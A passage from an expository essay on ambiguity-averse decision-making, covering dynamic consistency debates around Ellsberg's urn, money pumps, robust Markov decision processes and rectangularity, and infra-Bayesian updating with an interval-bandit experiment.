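
### Letting the plan determine the update

In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism. The agent first works out her best plan. When news arrives, she updates only the priors that leave the plan optimal and discards the rest.

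Suppose yellow wins and she planned to bet on black. After the news that the ball is not yellow, the lowest chance of red is 1/3, which comes from the mixture with 60 black balls. For her to keep her plan, the lowest chance of black must be at least as high. If the fewest black balls she considers possible is n, the lowest chance of black is n/(30 + n), which reaches 1/3 at n = 15. So she can keep her plan by discarding every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. If yellow loses and she planned to bet on red, she has no reason to discard any mixture.

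| Game | Mixtures she keeps | Chance of red after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow wins | 15 to 60 black balls | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Yellow loses | 0 to 60 black balls | 1/3 to 1 |

Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it extraordinary that the agent draws different conclusions from the same announcement about the same urn because of a prize she can no longer win. They add that the method gives her no guidance beyond sticking to her plan, since she needs the plan before she can update. A Bayesian can wait for the news and work out what to do only in the situation that arises, which may be far less work.

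Siniscalchi replies that beliefs of this kind depend on the plan by design, so pointing this out is not an argument against them. But he raises a similar worry with a different example. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow loses, the agent plans to bet on red and later updates every prior, so the chance of red is anywhere from 1/2 to 1. If yellow wins, Red-or-Yellow and Black-or-Yellow are both worth 2/3, and she may plan to bet on black. To keep that plan, she must discard every mixture except the one with 30 black balls, which gives red a chance of exactly 1/2. Allowing slightly more than 30 black balls breaks the tie and leaves her with a narrow range instead of a single prior.

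The news therefore removes all the ambiguity in one game but leaves much of it in the other. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view, dating back to Ellsberg, that ambiguity depends on the quality of one's information. The problem is specific to ambiguity, because an agent with a single prior who violates the independence axiom can also let forgone prizes influence her choices while remaining consistent about how likely each event is.

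Some of the strangeness goes away if we don't call the smaller set a belief. The agent could say that she believes what the full set implies, and that she bets on black because she is carrying out a plan she had good reasons to make. That claim is more modest, but then we can learn only what she planned from the smaller set.

### Refusing information as a commitment

Siniscalchi prefers to keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. His agent foresees what she will do later and treats it as a constraint on her present choices. He quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who in the 1950s described such a person as choosing "the best plan among those" she will follow. She turns down the stranger's first exchange if she expects the announcement and the second offer, so she avoids the sure loss. In the original game, she pays to avoid receiving the information.

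Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this aversion to information and think it should embarrass her. They note that a lack of reliable information is the usual reason for introducing ambiguity, so one would expect an ambiguity-averse person to value information more than others do.

Siniscalchi answers that the agent's refusal does not show that she dislikes information. Betting before the announcement gives her less information, but it also lets her choose while she still prefers black. To test how she values information alone, we have to let her commit to a complete plan both when she will hear the news and when she won't. She then can't lose by hearing it, because she can plan to ignore it.

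He modifies the game to show both effects. Without the news, the agent can choose only Red-or-Yellow, worth 1/3, or Black, worth 0. With the news, she can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red or black if it isn't.

| | Best available result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No news | Red-or-Yellow | 1/3 |
| News, and she can commit to a plan | Black-or-Yellow | 2/3 |
| News, and she cannot commit | Red-or-Yellow | 1/3 |

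The information is worth 1/3 to her if she can commit to a plan and nothing if she can't. In a richer example of his, the information keeps some value even without commitment.

This analysis is correct, but it leaves open whether the agent's need for commitment is reasonable. We don't think a smoker is irrational for throwing away her cigarettes so that she won't smoke them later. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker can't reason her craving away, whereas the agent adopted her way of handling uncertainty to help her think and is free to change it. Siniscalchi doubts this distinction, since both the craving and the later preference for red come from processes in the brain. He adds that if the agent dislikes where her method leads, she can drop it, and that decision theorists should study only the preferences she keeps after reflection.

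Both sides use roughly the same test of rationality: whether a person would stand by her choices after someone explained all their consequences. That makes the dispute partly empirical. Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that people sophisticated enough to foresee the reversal would give up ambiguity aversion, while Siniscalchi thinks this prediction reflects their own taste for dynamic consistency. An experiment could show people with Ellsberg's preferences the game with the announcement and then let them revise their original bets. Neither paper reports such an experiment, though Siniscalchi calls for more evidence about how people choose in these situations.

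He also rejects their view that people make Ellsberg's choices out of misplaced suspicion. He finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across many countries and age groups, are making the same mistake. But a habit that nearly everyone acquires from dealing with better-informed people would produce the same choices everywhere, so the number of replications is weak evidence against suspicion. Experiments designed to rule out suspicion are better evidence, and he cites one by Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti.

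Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, defends the models on other grounds. He argues that many of the criticisms do not apply to more recent models, that Ellsberg's examples are not the best place to see why a reasonable person might be averse to ambiguity, and that the critics underrate how well such preferences can explain economic behaviour. Objections to a particular formula or method of updating may not apply to a newer model. But if the model allows Ellsberg's choices and evaluates plans by their outcomes, the conflict between the two games remains, and anyone who uses it still has to give up something.

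The point about explaining behaviour is stronger, because a model may predict markets well even if its agents are not ideally rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that these models are not very plausible as psychology either. The models assume that people make Ellsberg's choices and yet calculate optimal portfolios and savings plans without error. Researchers have used investors' aversion to ambiguity to explain why stocks have earned so much more than bonds, but many other explanations fit the data. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the explanation from ambiguity was supposed to be better because it was founded on a theory of rational choice, and they dispute that foundation.

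### Whether anyone can exploit such an agent

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that returns her to where she started with less money. The forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* presents an ambiguity-averse method of choosing and claims that no money pump works against it.

The method is close to the maxmin rule with two priors. For Ellsberg's urn, one prior has 40 black and 20 yellow balls, and the other has 20 black and 40 yellow. Suppose utility is proportional to money and each bet pays $9. An agent who holds no other bets will buy or sell Red at $3. She will buy Black for at most $2 and sell it for at least $4, and her prices for Yellow are the same. She will buy or sell Black-or-Yellow at $6.

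The post compares this to trading boots. Someone may value a pair at $30 but refuse to pay $15 for a left boot unless she already has the right one. A bet on red is like a pair, a bet on black is like two left boots, and a bet on yellow is like two right boots. The price she will pay for one bet therefore depends on which other bets she holds.

As long as no news arrives, the claim is easy to prove for any agent who has a ranking index, satisfies monotonicity and accepts a trade only if it improves her total holdings. Each trade raises the index, so a series of trades cannot return her to her original holdings with less money, because monotonicity implies that the index would then be lower than at the start. The proof does not require her preferences to have an expected-utility representation.

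The difficulty arises when she learns something between trades. Suppose she holds a bet that pays $9 on black if a fair coin lands heads and $9 on yellow if it lands tails. The bet is worth $3 to her because the coin removes the ambiguity. If the coin lands heads, she is left with a bet on black, which is worth only $2 under the maxmin rule. She would then pay almost $1 to exchange it for another bet that depends on a new toss, and she would pay again after that toss. Eventually the coin lands heads again, and she holds the same bet on black with less money.

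The method in the post avoids this by keeping a record of the hedge she used to have. Her current position has an expected value under each of the two priors. If news moves these two values apart, she cancels the change by applying a correction to all later comparisons. After the coin lands heads, her bet on black would be worth $4 under one prior and $2 under the other. The correction subtracts $1 from the first value and adds $1 to the second, so the bet is still worth $3 under both. A new toss would be worth $3 under both priors without the correction, but $2 and $4 with it. She judges the toss by the lower value, so she keeps her bet.

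The same correction makes her keep her plan in the game with the announcement. Suppose yellow wins, she planned to bet on black, and the ball turns out not to be yellow. With a prize of 1, her options have these values:

| | Value with 40 black balls | Value with 20 black balls | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, no correction | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Black, no correction | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
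| Red, with correction | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Black, with correction | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Without the correction, she would switch to red. If yellow had been a losing colour and she had planned to choose red, the correction would have had the opposite sign, and she would have kept red.

The method resists money pumps by giving up consequentialism. Two people can hold the same bet on black and know the same things about the urn, but price a new bet differently because one of them would have held a bet on yellow if a coin had landed the other way. The post calls the correction "the ghost of a departed bet". It compares the agent to the mother in Machina's example, who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. Once it has landed, she gives the treat to the winner and does not want to toss again, because both children have already had their chance.

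The post's claim is therefore plausible for the method it describes, but it does not cover every ambiguity-averse agent. Someone who updates each prior, forgets her earlier plans and does not look ahead can suffer a sure loss. Looking ahead protects her only from offers she foresees, so the stranger can still exploit her if his second offer is a surprise.

### Sure losses and forgone gains

An agent who can't be money-pumped may still miss a sure profit. In the discussion under the post, a critic offers such an agent three bets that each pay $9 if they win: one on black for $2.50, one on yellow for $2.50 and one on red for $3.01. Together they cost $8.01 and always pay $9. She accepts them as a bundle, but if they come one at a time and without warning, she refuses each one and misses a sure 99 cents. Soares's Sir Percy missed a sure 10 cents in the same way.

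The post's reply is that someone who refuses a single left boot has not thrown away money just because a matching right boot turns up the next day. This seems right as far as it goes. A Bayesian who gives each colour a probability of one third doesn't collect the sure 99 cents either, because he refuses the bet on red at $3.01. He buys the other two bets and expects to gain $1, but he loses $5 if the ball is red. His advantage is an expected gain under his own prior, which the maxmin agent does not accept as the right measure.

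Another critic describes two people who are identical except for their bets. One bet has a known 1/2 chance of winning, and the other has a chance somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4. The government offers each person 0.1 in utility if they swap. Two Bayesians who put the uncertain chance at 1/2 swap, and each gains 0.1. Two maxmin agents do not, because the one with the known bet would give up 0.5 for 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The critic thinks the maxmin agents have clearly lost something, since swapping would have left the pair with the same two bets plus the subsidy.

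But if one person had $100 and the other a rock, the same argument would oblige the owner of the money to trade, since the pair would still end up with the same two things plus a subsidy. Nobody accepts that conclusion. The author also reverses the example. If the known chance is 1/4 instead of 1/2, the maxmin agents exchange bets and collect the subsidy, while the Bayesian with the uncertain bet refuses to give up 0.5 for 0.35. Whether a refusal counts as a loss depends on how much the uncertain bet is worth, which is what the two sides disagree about.

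A sure loss is a much more serious objection, because it leaves the agent worse off by her own ranking. But avoiding sure losses is not much of an achievement, since someone who refused every trade would avoid them too. Ambiguity aversion can also put a dealer at a disadvantage in a market. A Bayesian dealer can buy and sell at almost the same price, while an ambiguity-averse dealer needs a wide gap between her buying and selling prices, so customers will prefer the Bayesian.

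### Choosing one policy for good

An agent who foresees that she will change her mind could also change the way she makes decisions. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two earlier bets on Soares's biased coin she will be offered, the one on heads or the one on tails. Sir Percy valued each at −$0.06. If she must answer before the fair coin lands, accepting is worth $0.05 to her, the same value Sir Percy gave to picking a bet by his own coin toss. Once she sees how the fair coin landed, she refuses whichever bet she is offered.

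She would therefore pay up to $0.05 not to see the fair coin before answering. She would pay just as much to rewrite her decision procedure so that she accepts whichever bet comes up. In the game with the announcement, a rewrite that made her stick to black would be worth 1/3.

She would naturally become an agent who commits to one policy, which specifies what to do after every possible observation. She chooses the policy with the highest value under the maxmin rule before she observes anything, then follows it without reconsidering. Every course of action open to her old self is also a policy, so she cannot do worse by her original ranking. Free information never harms her, and at the outset she has no reason to rewrite herself again.

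Whether this removes her ambiguity aversion altogether depends on which offers she expects, even if the aversion appears only when she updates.

| Offers she expects | Value of accepting every offer | Her policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bet on heads | −$0.06 | Refuse |
| Only the bet on tails | −$0.06 | Refuse |
| One of the bets, chosen by a fair coin | $0.05 | Accept |
| Both bets, one after the other | $0.10 | Accept |
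| One of the bets, chosen by someone who may know the bias | −$0.06 | Refuse |

She still refuses a bet if nothing else in her policy offsets it. But if she knew that both bets might come, she no longer makes Sir Percy's mistake when they come one after the other. She is now averse only to policies whose overall value depends on the unknown odds. The last row also distinguishes her caution about unknown odds from the timing of her decision. Deciding in advance does not help her if the person who chooses the bet can exploit what he knows.

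Such an agent is closer to a Bayesian than an agent who updates each prior is. Her policy is also optimal for a least favourable prior, under the same conditions as for a maxmin choice from a single menu. But that prior changes with the offers she expects, just as it changed with the menu, and no single prior makes her policies in the first two rows of the table both optimal.

The maxmin agent also would not necessarily gain by rewriting herself as a Bayesian with the least favourable prior, because other policies may be equally good under that prior but worse in their own worst cases. In Ellsberg's urn, a Bayesian who gives each colour a probability of one third is indifferent between betting on Black, betting on Yellow and tossing a coin to choose between them. The maxmin agent prefers the toss, so she would have to tell her Bayesian successor how to break the tie.

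Choosing a permanent policy also requires a starting point. Someone who first hears of the urn after the announcement has no earlier plan to follow, and she may choose differently from someone who made a plan before it. The method in *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* has the same gap because it does not determine the initial correction, although zero is the obvious choice. And a long-lived agent could not write out a policy for every possible observation. She would need an update rule that keeps enough information about the ruled-out possibilities to reproduce the policy step by step, as the infra-Bayesian update does.

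## Worst-case planning in Markov decision processes

Planning methods in reinforcement learning avoid having to write out a response to every possible history by assuming that the agent's current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The standard model of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
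- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward's value shrinks for each step of delay

In a Markov decision process, a state is the agent's situation at one step, such as a robot's position. This differs from Savage's framework, where a state settles everything the agent is unsure about.

The agent's policy may choose actions at random, and it may depend on the whole history. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. If v(s) is the highest value available from state s, then

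v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × v(s′)), with the sum running over all next states s′.

This is the Bellman equation. One can solve it by guessing v, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The solution also gives a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is optimal even among policies that depend on the past.

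### The robust version

The agent often has to estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimate may do badly if the estimate is slightly wrong. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition model P lies in some set, and it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. This is the maxmin rule, with policies as acts and transition models as priors.

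Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces worst-case planning in Markov decision processes back to 1973. The version most people now use comes from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. In this version, if a statistical method produces sets that contain the true model 95 per cent of the time, the robust policy will achieve at least its calculated worst-case value at least 95 per cent of the time.

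The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over models:

v(s) = max over π of min over P of Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × v(s′)), with the sum running over all a and s′.

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. For any closed set of models, the equation has exactly one solution, but that solution is not always the best worst-case value. The equation takes the minimum over models separately at each state, so it may use one model in one state and a different model in the next. If the set doesn't contain that combination, the solution is too low.

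The equation is therefore safe to use when the set already contains every such combination. Such a set is s-rectangular, meaning that the opponent can choose the transitions out of each state independently of the other states. In an sa-rectangular set, the opponent can also choose them independently for each action. Grand-Clément proves that, for closed convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting points only if the set is s-rectangular. The equation is right only when a single model in the set is the worst one in every state at once, and only a rectangular set contains such a model whatever the payoffs are.

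*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) examines whether non-rectangular uncertainty sets could also allow dynamic programming in most practical cases. Some do if rewards never depend on the next state, but each policy then has the same worst-case value as under a larger, rectangular set. The links between states therefore don't affect how the agent evaluates its policies.

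Epstein and Schneider's condition for dynamic consistency is the same requirement applied to a tree of histories, with each history treated as a state. The opponent can then choose the probabilities at each branching point independently, so the agent can plan backwards from the end and keep to its plan.

### Two tosses of one coin

Suppose somebody tosses Soares's coin twice, and its chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. The agent may bet on heads for the first toss and on tails for the second. As before, each bet costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 if it wins.

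If the chance of heads is p on both tosses, the two bets together have an expected gain of 1.10 × p + 1.10 × (1 − p) − 1.00 = $0.10, whatever p is. A rectangular set also allows the chance of heads to be 0.4 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second. Each bet then loses $0.06 on average, for a total of $0.12. An agent that solves the robust Bellman equation therefore refuses both bets and gains nothing.

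The equation gives the right answer for two different coins, each with its own unknown bias. But the agent knows there is only one coin, and the rectangular set that makes planning tractable also removes the hedge because it cannot represent this knowledge.

An agent that keeps the original set will plan to take both bets, a plan worth $0.10. After the first toss, the chance of heads is still either 0.4 or 0.6, so the bet on tails alone has a worst case of −$0.06. As in the game with the announcement, the agent must either abandon its plan or let something that is already over affect its choice.

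Grand-Clément gives an example in which the right action depends on where the agent might have started. In a simplified version, an unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects two rooms. The agent collects 1 − p in room A. In room B, it can choose a safe option worth 0 or a risky one worth 2p − 1. If it knows it will start in B, it should take the safe option, because the risky one could lose 1. If a fair coin decides where it starts, its best policy is to take the risky option in B with probability ½. This policy has an expected value of ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼ for every p, while always playing safe in B could have an expected value of 0. In the trilemma of dynamic choice, such an agent gives up consequentialism, while one with a rectangular set restricts its ambiguity.

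A hedge can also lose its value within a single state. Suppose the agent makes one bet and can choose the side. If the set is s-rectangular, choosing by tossing a fair coin of its own is worth $0.05, as it was for Sir Percy. If the set is sa-rectangular, the opponent can use a bias of 0.4 when the agent bets on heads and 0.6 when it bets on tails, so the toss is worth −$0.06. Sa-rectangularity makes computation easier because some optimal policy never randomises, but it makes no sense for a coin whose bias doesn't depend on the agent's bet.

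### What happens to learning

Another consequence is that an agent can do better by remembering what it has learned. Grand-Clément's example amounts to a machine with two buttons. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After visiting either state, the agent returns to the machine. Without memory, it can do no better than press a button at random every time, which is worth 2.37 with γ = 0.9. If it presses a button at random the first time and remembers the result, it can reach the good state every time after that. This strategy is worth 4.29 whichever button is the good one.

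Now suppose the set also includes all the models in between, in which the first button leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If p is one half, there is nothing to learn, and the best worst-case value falls back to 2.37. Grand-Clément proves more generally that for any closed, convex and s-rectangular set, some policy without memory has the best possible worst-case value. Learning can still help if the true model isn't the worst one, but the worst-case criterion doesn't count that benefit.

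### How hard the general problem is

If we want to keep the links between states, computation becomes a serious obstacle. Grand-Clément shows that even working out the worst-case value of one given policy is NP-hard for general convex sets, which means that no known algorithm can do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof, which he adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors, goes roughly as follows:

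1. Take a map of n towns connected by one-way roads. The agent has no choices to make. It starts at home, travels at random, and earns 1 whenever it is at home.
2. The set contains every transition model that uses only these roads and in which the probabilities of entering each town also add up to one. This last condition links the towns, so the set is not rectangular.
3. The opponent wants to keep the agent away from home. Because of the condition in step 2, the average time before it returns cannot exceed n steps, so the agent's value is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).
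4. The opponent can push the value down to this bound only if there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore tell us whether such a trip exists, which is a famous NP-hard problem.

Finding the policy with the best worst-case value is NP-hard in general, even with only two models. According to *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021), without rectangularity no polynomial-time method can guarantee a close approximation in general unless P = NP, even if the agent gets a bonus for randomising.

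The difficulty comes specifically from uncertainty about transitions. Grand-Clément shows that an agent that knows the transitions and is unsure only about the rewards can use linear programming to find the best policy for a finite list of possible reward functions, without assuming rectangularity. This works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, whereas the transition probabilities multiply along each path.

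### Limiting the opponent instead

One response is to let the opponent choose separately in each state but limit how much it can do in total. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) studies sets in which only a limited number of states can depart from the expected model. This limit is appealing because separate estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the worst possible direction. But the problem is NP-hard when the agent must fix its policy in advance, even if each state's possible parameters form only a line segment.

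Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, had more success with a limit on the total error across the whole transition model. The opponent can divide this total among the states and actions in any way. Each division gives an sa-rectangular set, which is easy to handle, and the whole uncertainty set is the union of these infinitely many sets. They used this to derive what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating policies under non-rectangular uncertainty, which did significantly better than brute force in their tests.

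The two tosses show how much each kind of limit helps. Suppose the agent's best guess is that the coin is fair.

| What the opponent may choose | Worst expected gain from the two bets |
|---|---|
| One bias from 0.4 to 0.6 for both tosses | $0.10 |
| Any bias from 0.4 to 0.6, but on one toss only, with the other fair | −$0.01 |
| Two biases whose squared distances from 0.5 add up to at most 0.01 | −$0.06 |
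| Any bias from 0.4 to 0.6 on each toss | −$0.12 |

Both limits make the agent less pessimistic than the rectangular set does, but neither recovers the $0.10, because they restrict the size or number of the errors, while the hedge depends on the two errors being the same. Kumar and colleagues have therefore made progress, but not on the case that matters most for hedging, in which one unknown parameter affects several states.

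*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) deals with sets linked by shared parameters, for agents that care about their long-run average reward. The paper notes that a Bellman-type equation typically fails for such sets, and that the best policy may have to depend on the past. Memory is especially valuable here because a finite period of experimenting does not affect a long-run average. In the two-model version of the button machine, an agent that learns eventually gets a reward every second step, while the best agent without memory gets one every fourth step on average.

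Rectangularity does not always make planning tractable. Some people find worst-case value too pessimistic and would rather minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the true model. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that this is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. The best policy for a model depends on its transitions in every state, so regret links the states even when the uncertainty set doesn't.

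Most research on learning still lets the opponent choose afresh. Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, study an agent that acts in continuous time and maximises its lowest expected reward. The agent knows only that the volatility of the noise in its environment lies between two bounds. Because the volatility may change at any moment within those bounds, they can derive a continuous-time counterpart of the robust Bellman equation. They prove that, if the dynamics are linear and the rewards quadratic, the agent should explore by drawing its actions from a normal distribution whose variance depends on the bounds. The theorems cover a system with a single state variable, a much simpler setting than that of the large neural networks that most reinforcement learning now uses.

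### Whether an ordinary reward can express the caution

Grand-Clément proves that, when the rewards and options are fixed and the set of models is closed, convex and s-rectangular, the robust policy is also optimal for an ordinary agent that is certain of one particular model in the set. This model corresponds to the least favourable prior. For a single bet on either side of the coin, it is the model in which the coin is fair.

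An ordinary agent trained on this model may still not be robust, because policies that tie under the least favourable prior can perform differently under other priors. If the coin is fair, always betting on heads is worth $0.05 per bet, the same as choosing a side at random, but it loses $0.06 per bet on average if the true probability of heads is 0.4.

One could instead keep a trusted model P₀ and put the caution into the reward. For an sa-rectangular set, this is always possible for one fully specified problem. Let v be the solution of the robust Bellman equation, and define a new reward

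r′(s, a) = min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × v(s′)) − γ × Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

If we put r′ and P₀ into the ordinary Bellman equation, the terms with P₀ cancel and leave the robust equation, so v solves both. An ordinary agent with reward r′ therefore has the same optimal actions as the robust agent.

But the new reward contains v, which depends on everything the agent could do later. Suppose a door leads to the left room with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to the right room. In the trusted model, this probability is 0.5. Without discounting, if the left room is worth 10 and the right room 0, going through the door is worth 4 in the worst case and 5 under the trusted model, so r′ is −1.

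Suppose a new option in the right room makes that room worth 8. The door is then worth 8.8 in the worst case and 9 under the trusted model, so r′ should be only −0.2. An agent with the old reward of −1 values the door at 8 and would choose a sure 8.5 instead, but the robust agent would choose the door. Whoever designs the reward has to solve the robust problem first, and again whenever the options change.

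A reward that gets the optimal policy right can still misrank the other policies. Suppose each room offers a prize of 10. One policy takes the prize only in the left room, and another takes it only in the right room. Each has a worst-case value of 4. A third policy tosses a fair coin in either room and takes the prize on heads. Its worst-case value is 5, because it gets the prize half the time whichever room it reaches.

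No ordinary reward can rank the third policy above both of the others. Under any single model, the third policy gives each history the average of the probabilities that the first two give it, so its expected total reward is the average of theirs. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history. A reward that ranked the third policy highest would have to depend on something that no history records, such as the probability with which the agent would have taken the prize in the room it didn't reach.

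## An infra-Bayesian agent on bandit problems

Robust planning in a Markov decision process guarantees nothing if the true transition probabilities lie outside the agent's set of models. The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents require a stricter assumption, which learning theorists call realizability, that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. This is hard to defend for an agent acting in the real world, which contains the agent and is more complex than anything the agent can compute.

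In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism, a form of maxmin reasoning. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that an agent that cannot describe its whole environment may still learn some of its properties. For example, one hypothesis could be that every second bit in a stream is 0. This leaves the other bits open, so the hypothesis is a set of priors, containing every distribution over streams with that property. The true world only has to fit one such partial description, and the agent assumes the worst about everything the description leaves open.

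### A-measures and two ways of combining hypotheses

The basic object of the theory is the a-measure, short for affine measure. It consists of a probability distribution μ over complete histories, a scale λ and an offset b, where λ and b are at least 0. If f gives the total reward of each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b

A hypothesis is a set of a-measures. The lower expectation of f is the lowest value that any a-measure in the set assigns to it, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is the maxmin rule. If every scale is 1 but the offsets differ, it is the variational rule, with the offset as the penalty.

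An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways. In a weighted mixture, it averages their lower expectations using prior weights. In an unweighted union, it puts all the a-measures into one set and takes the lowest value. Suppose a policy has a lower expectation of 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under another. The policy's value is 0.5 under an equally weighted mixture and 0.2 under a union. If each hypothesis contains only one probability distribution, the mixture is an ordinary Bayesian prior and the union is a set of priors. The agent can also nest the two methods, for example by taking a union of several weighted mixtures.

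### How the update keeps the plan

When the agent receives news, it changes each a-measure as follows:

1. It removes the histories that the news rules out, without rescaling the probabilities of the rest.
2. It works out how much those histories contributed to the expected reward of its plan, and adds this amount to the offset.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a reward of 0 in every history has a lower expectation of 0, and a reward of 1 in every history has a lower expectation of 1.

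The third step applies the same shift and the same scale to every a-measure, so it doesn't affect how the agent ranks its options.

In the game with the announcement, the agent hears that the ball from Ellsberg's urn is not yellow and must bet on red or black. Each possible mixture starts as an a-measure with scale 1 and offset 0. The second step adds the probability of yellow to the offset if yellow wins, and nothing if yellow loses. The table gives the values after the first two steps for the two extreme mixtures.

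| | No black balls | 60 black balls | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow wins, bet on red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow wins, bet on black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yellow loses, bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow loses, bet on black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The lower values equal the values of the four plans before the news, so the agent bets on black in the first game and on red in the second, as it planned. The update preserves the values of plans in general. Before the news, a plan's value under an a-measure is the contribution of the histories consistent with the news plus the contribution of those the news rules out. The update moves the second part into the offset and leaves the sum unchanged. The offset therefore has the same function as the "ghost of a departed bet" in the method that resists money pumps.

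Like that method, the update achieves dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa illustrates this. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no weights to the two environments.

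Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent says "tails". If it would have said "heads" on tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 and 0.25, while saying "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75, so it says "heads". The agent's answer on heads therefore depends on what it would have said on tails, even though a fair coin landing heads is no evidence about which environment the agent is in. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about plan-dependent updating applies here too.

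Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in 1993, in terms of preferences. Infra-Bayesianism is new mainly in combining such a rule with a theory of how agents learn from rewards.

### The interval bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, accepted at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. Their program stores only the corner points of each set of a-measures, which is enough because the first two steps of the update are linear and create no new corners. When they gave the agent a single a-measure, it made exactly the same choices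 as a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

The first test of unweighted uncertainty has two arms that pay 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial process resets both probabilities each round. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4.

Aryal and colleagues measure performance by regret, which here is the expected reward an agent misses by not pulling the better arm. Pulling arm 2 gives a regret of at most 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Pulling arm 1 can give a regret of 0.5, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls arm 2, so it has a lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian who pulls arm 1. But the Bayesians in this comparison had priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed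 range. With a uniform prior, the arms have average chances of 0.5 and 0.6, and a Bayesian also pulls arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't have the lowest possible worst-case regret, because it maximises worst-case reward instead. Pulling arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise would reduce worst-case regret to 0.19.

The agent also never learns. If arm 1 had a 0.7 chance of reward and arm 2 a 0.4 chance for a thousand rounds, the agent would stay with arm 2 and collect about 400 instead of about 700. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because whoever sets the probabilities might be making arm 1 look attractive with the aim of lowering its chance once the agent switches.

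That defence seems too strong. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) discusses adversarial bandits, in which the rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a finite number of arms, there are algorithms whose total reward over N rounds falls short of the best single arm's by at most an amount proportional to √N, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Since arm 2 always has a chance of at least 0.4, such an algorithm would also average almost 0.4 or more in the long run, and in the example above it would approach 0.7. It would lose some reward while trying both arms.

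### The trap bandit

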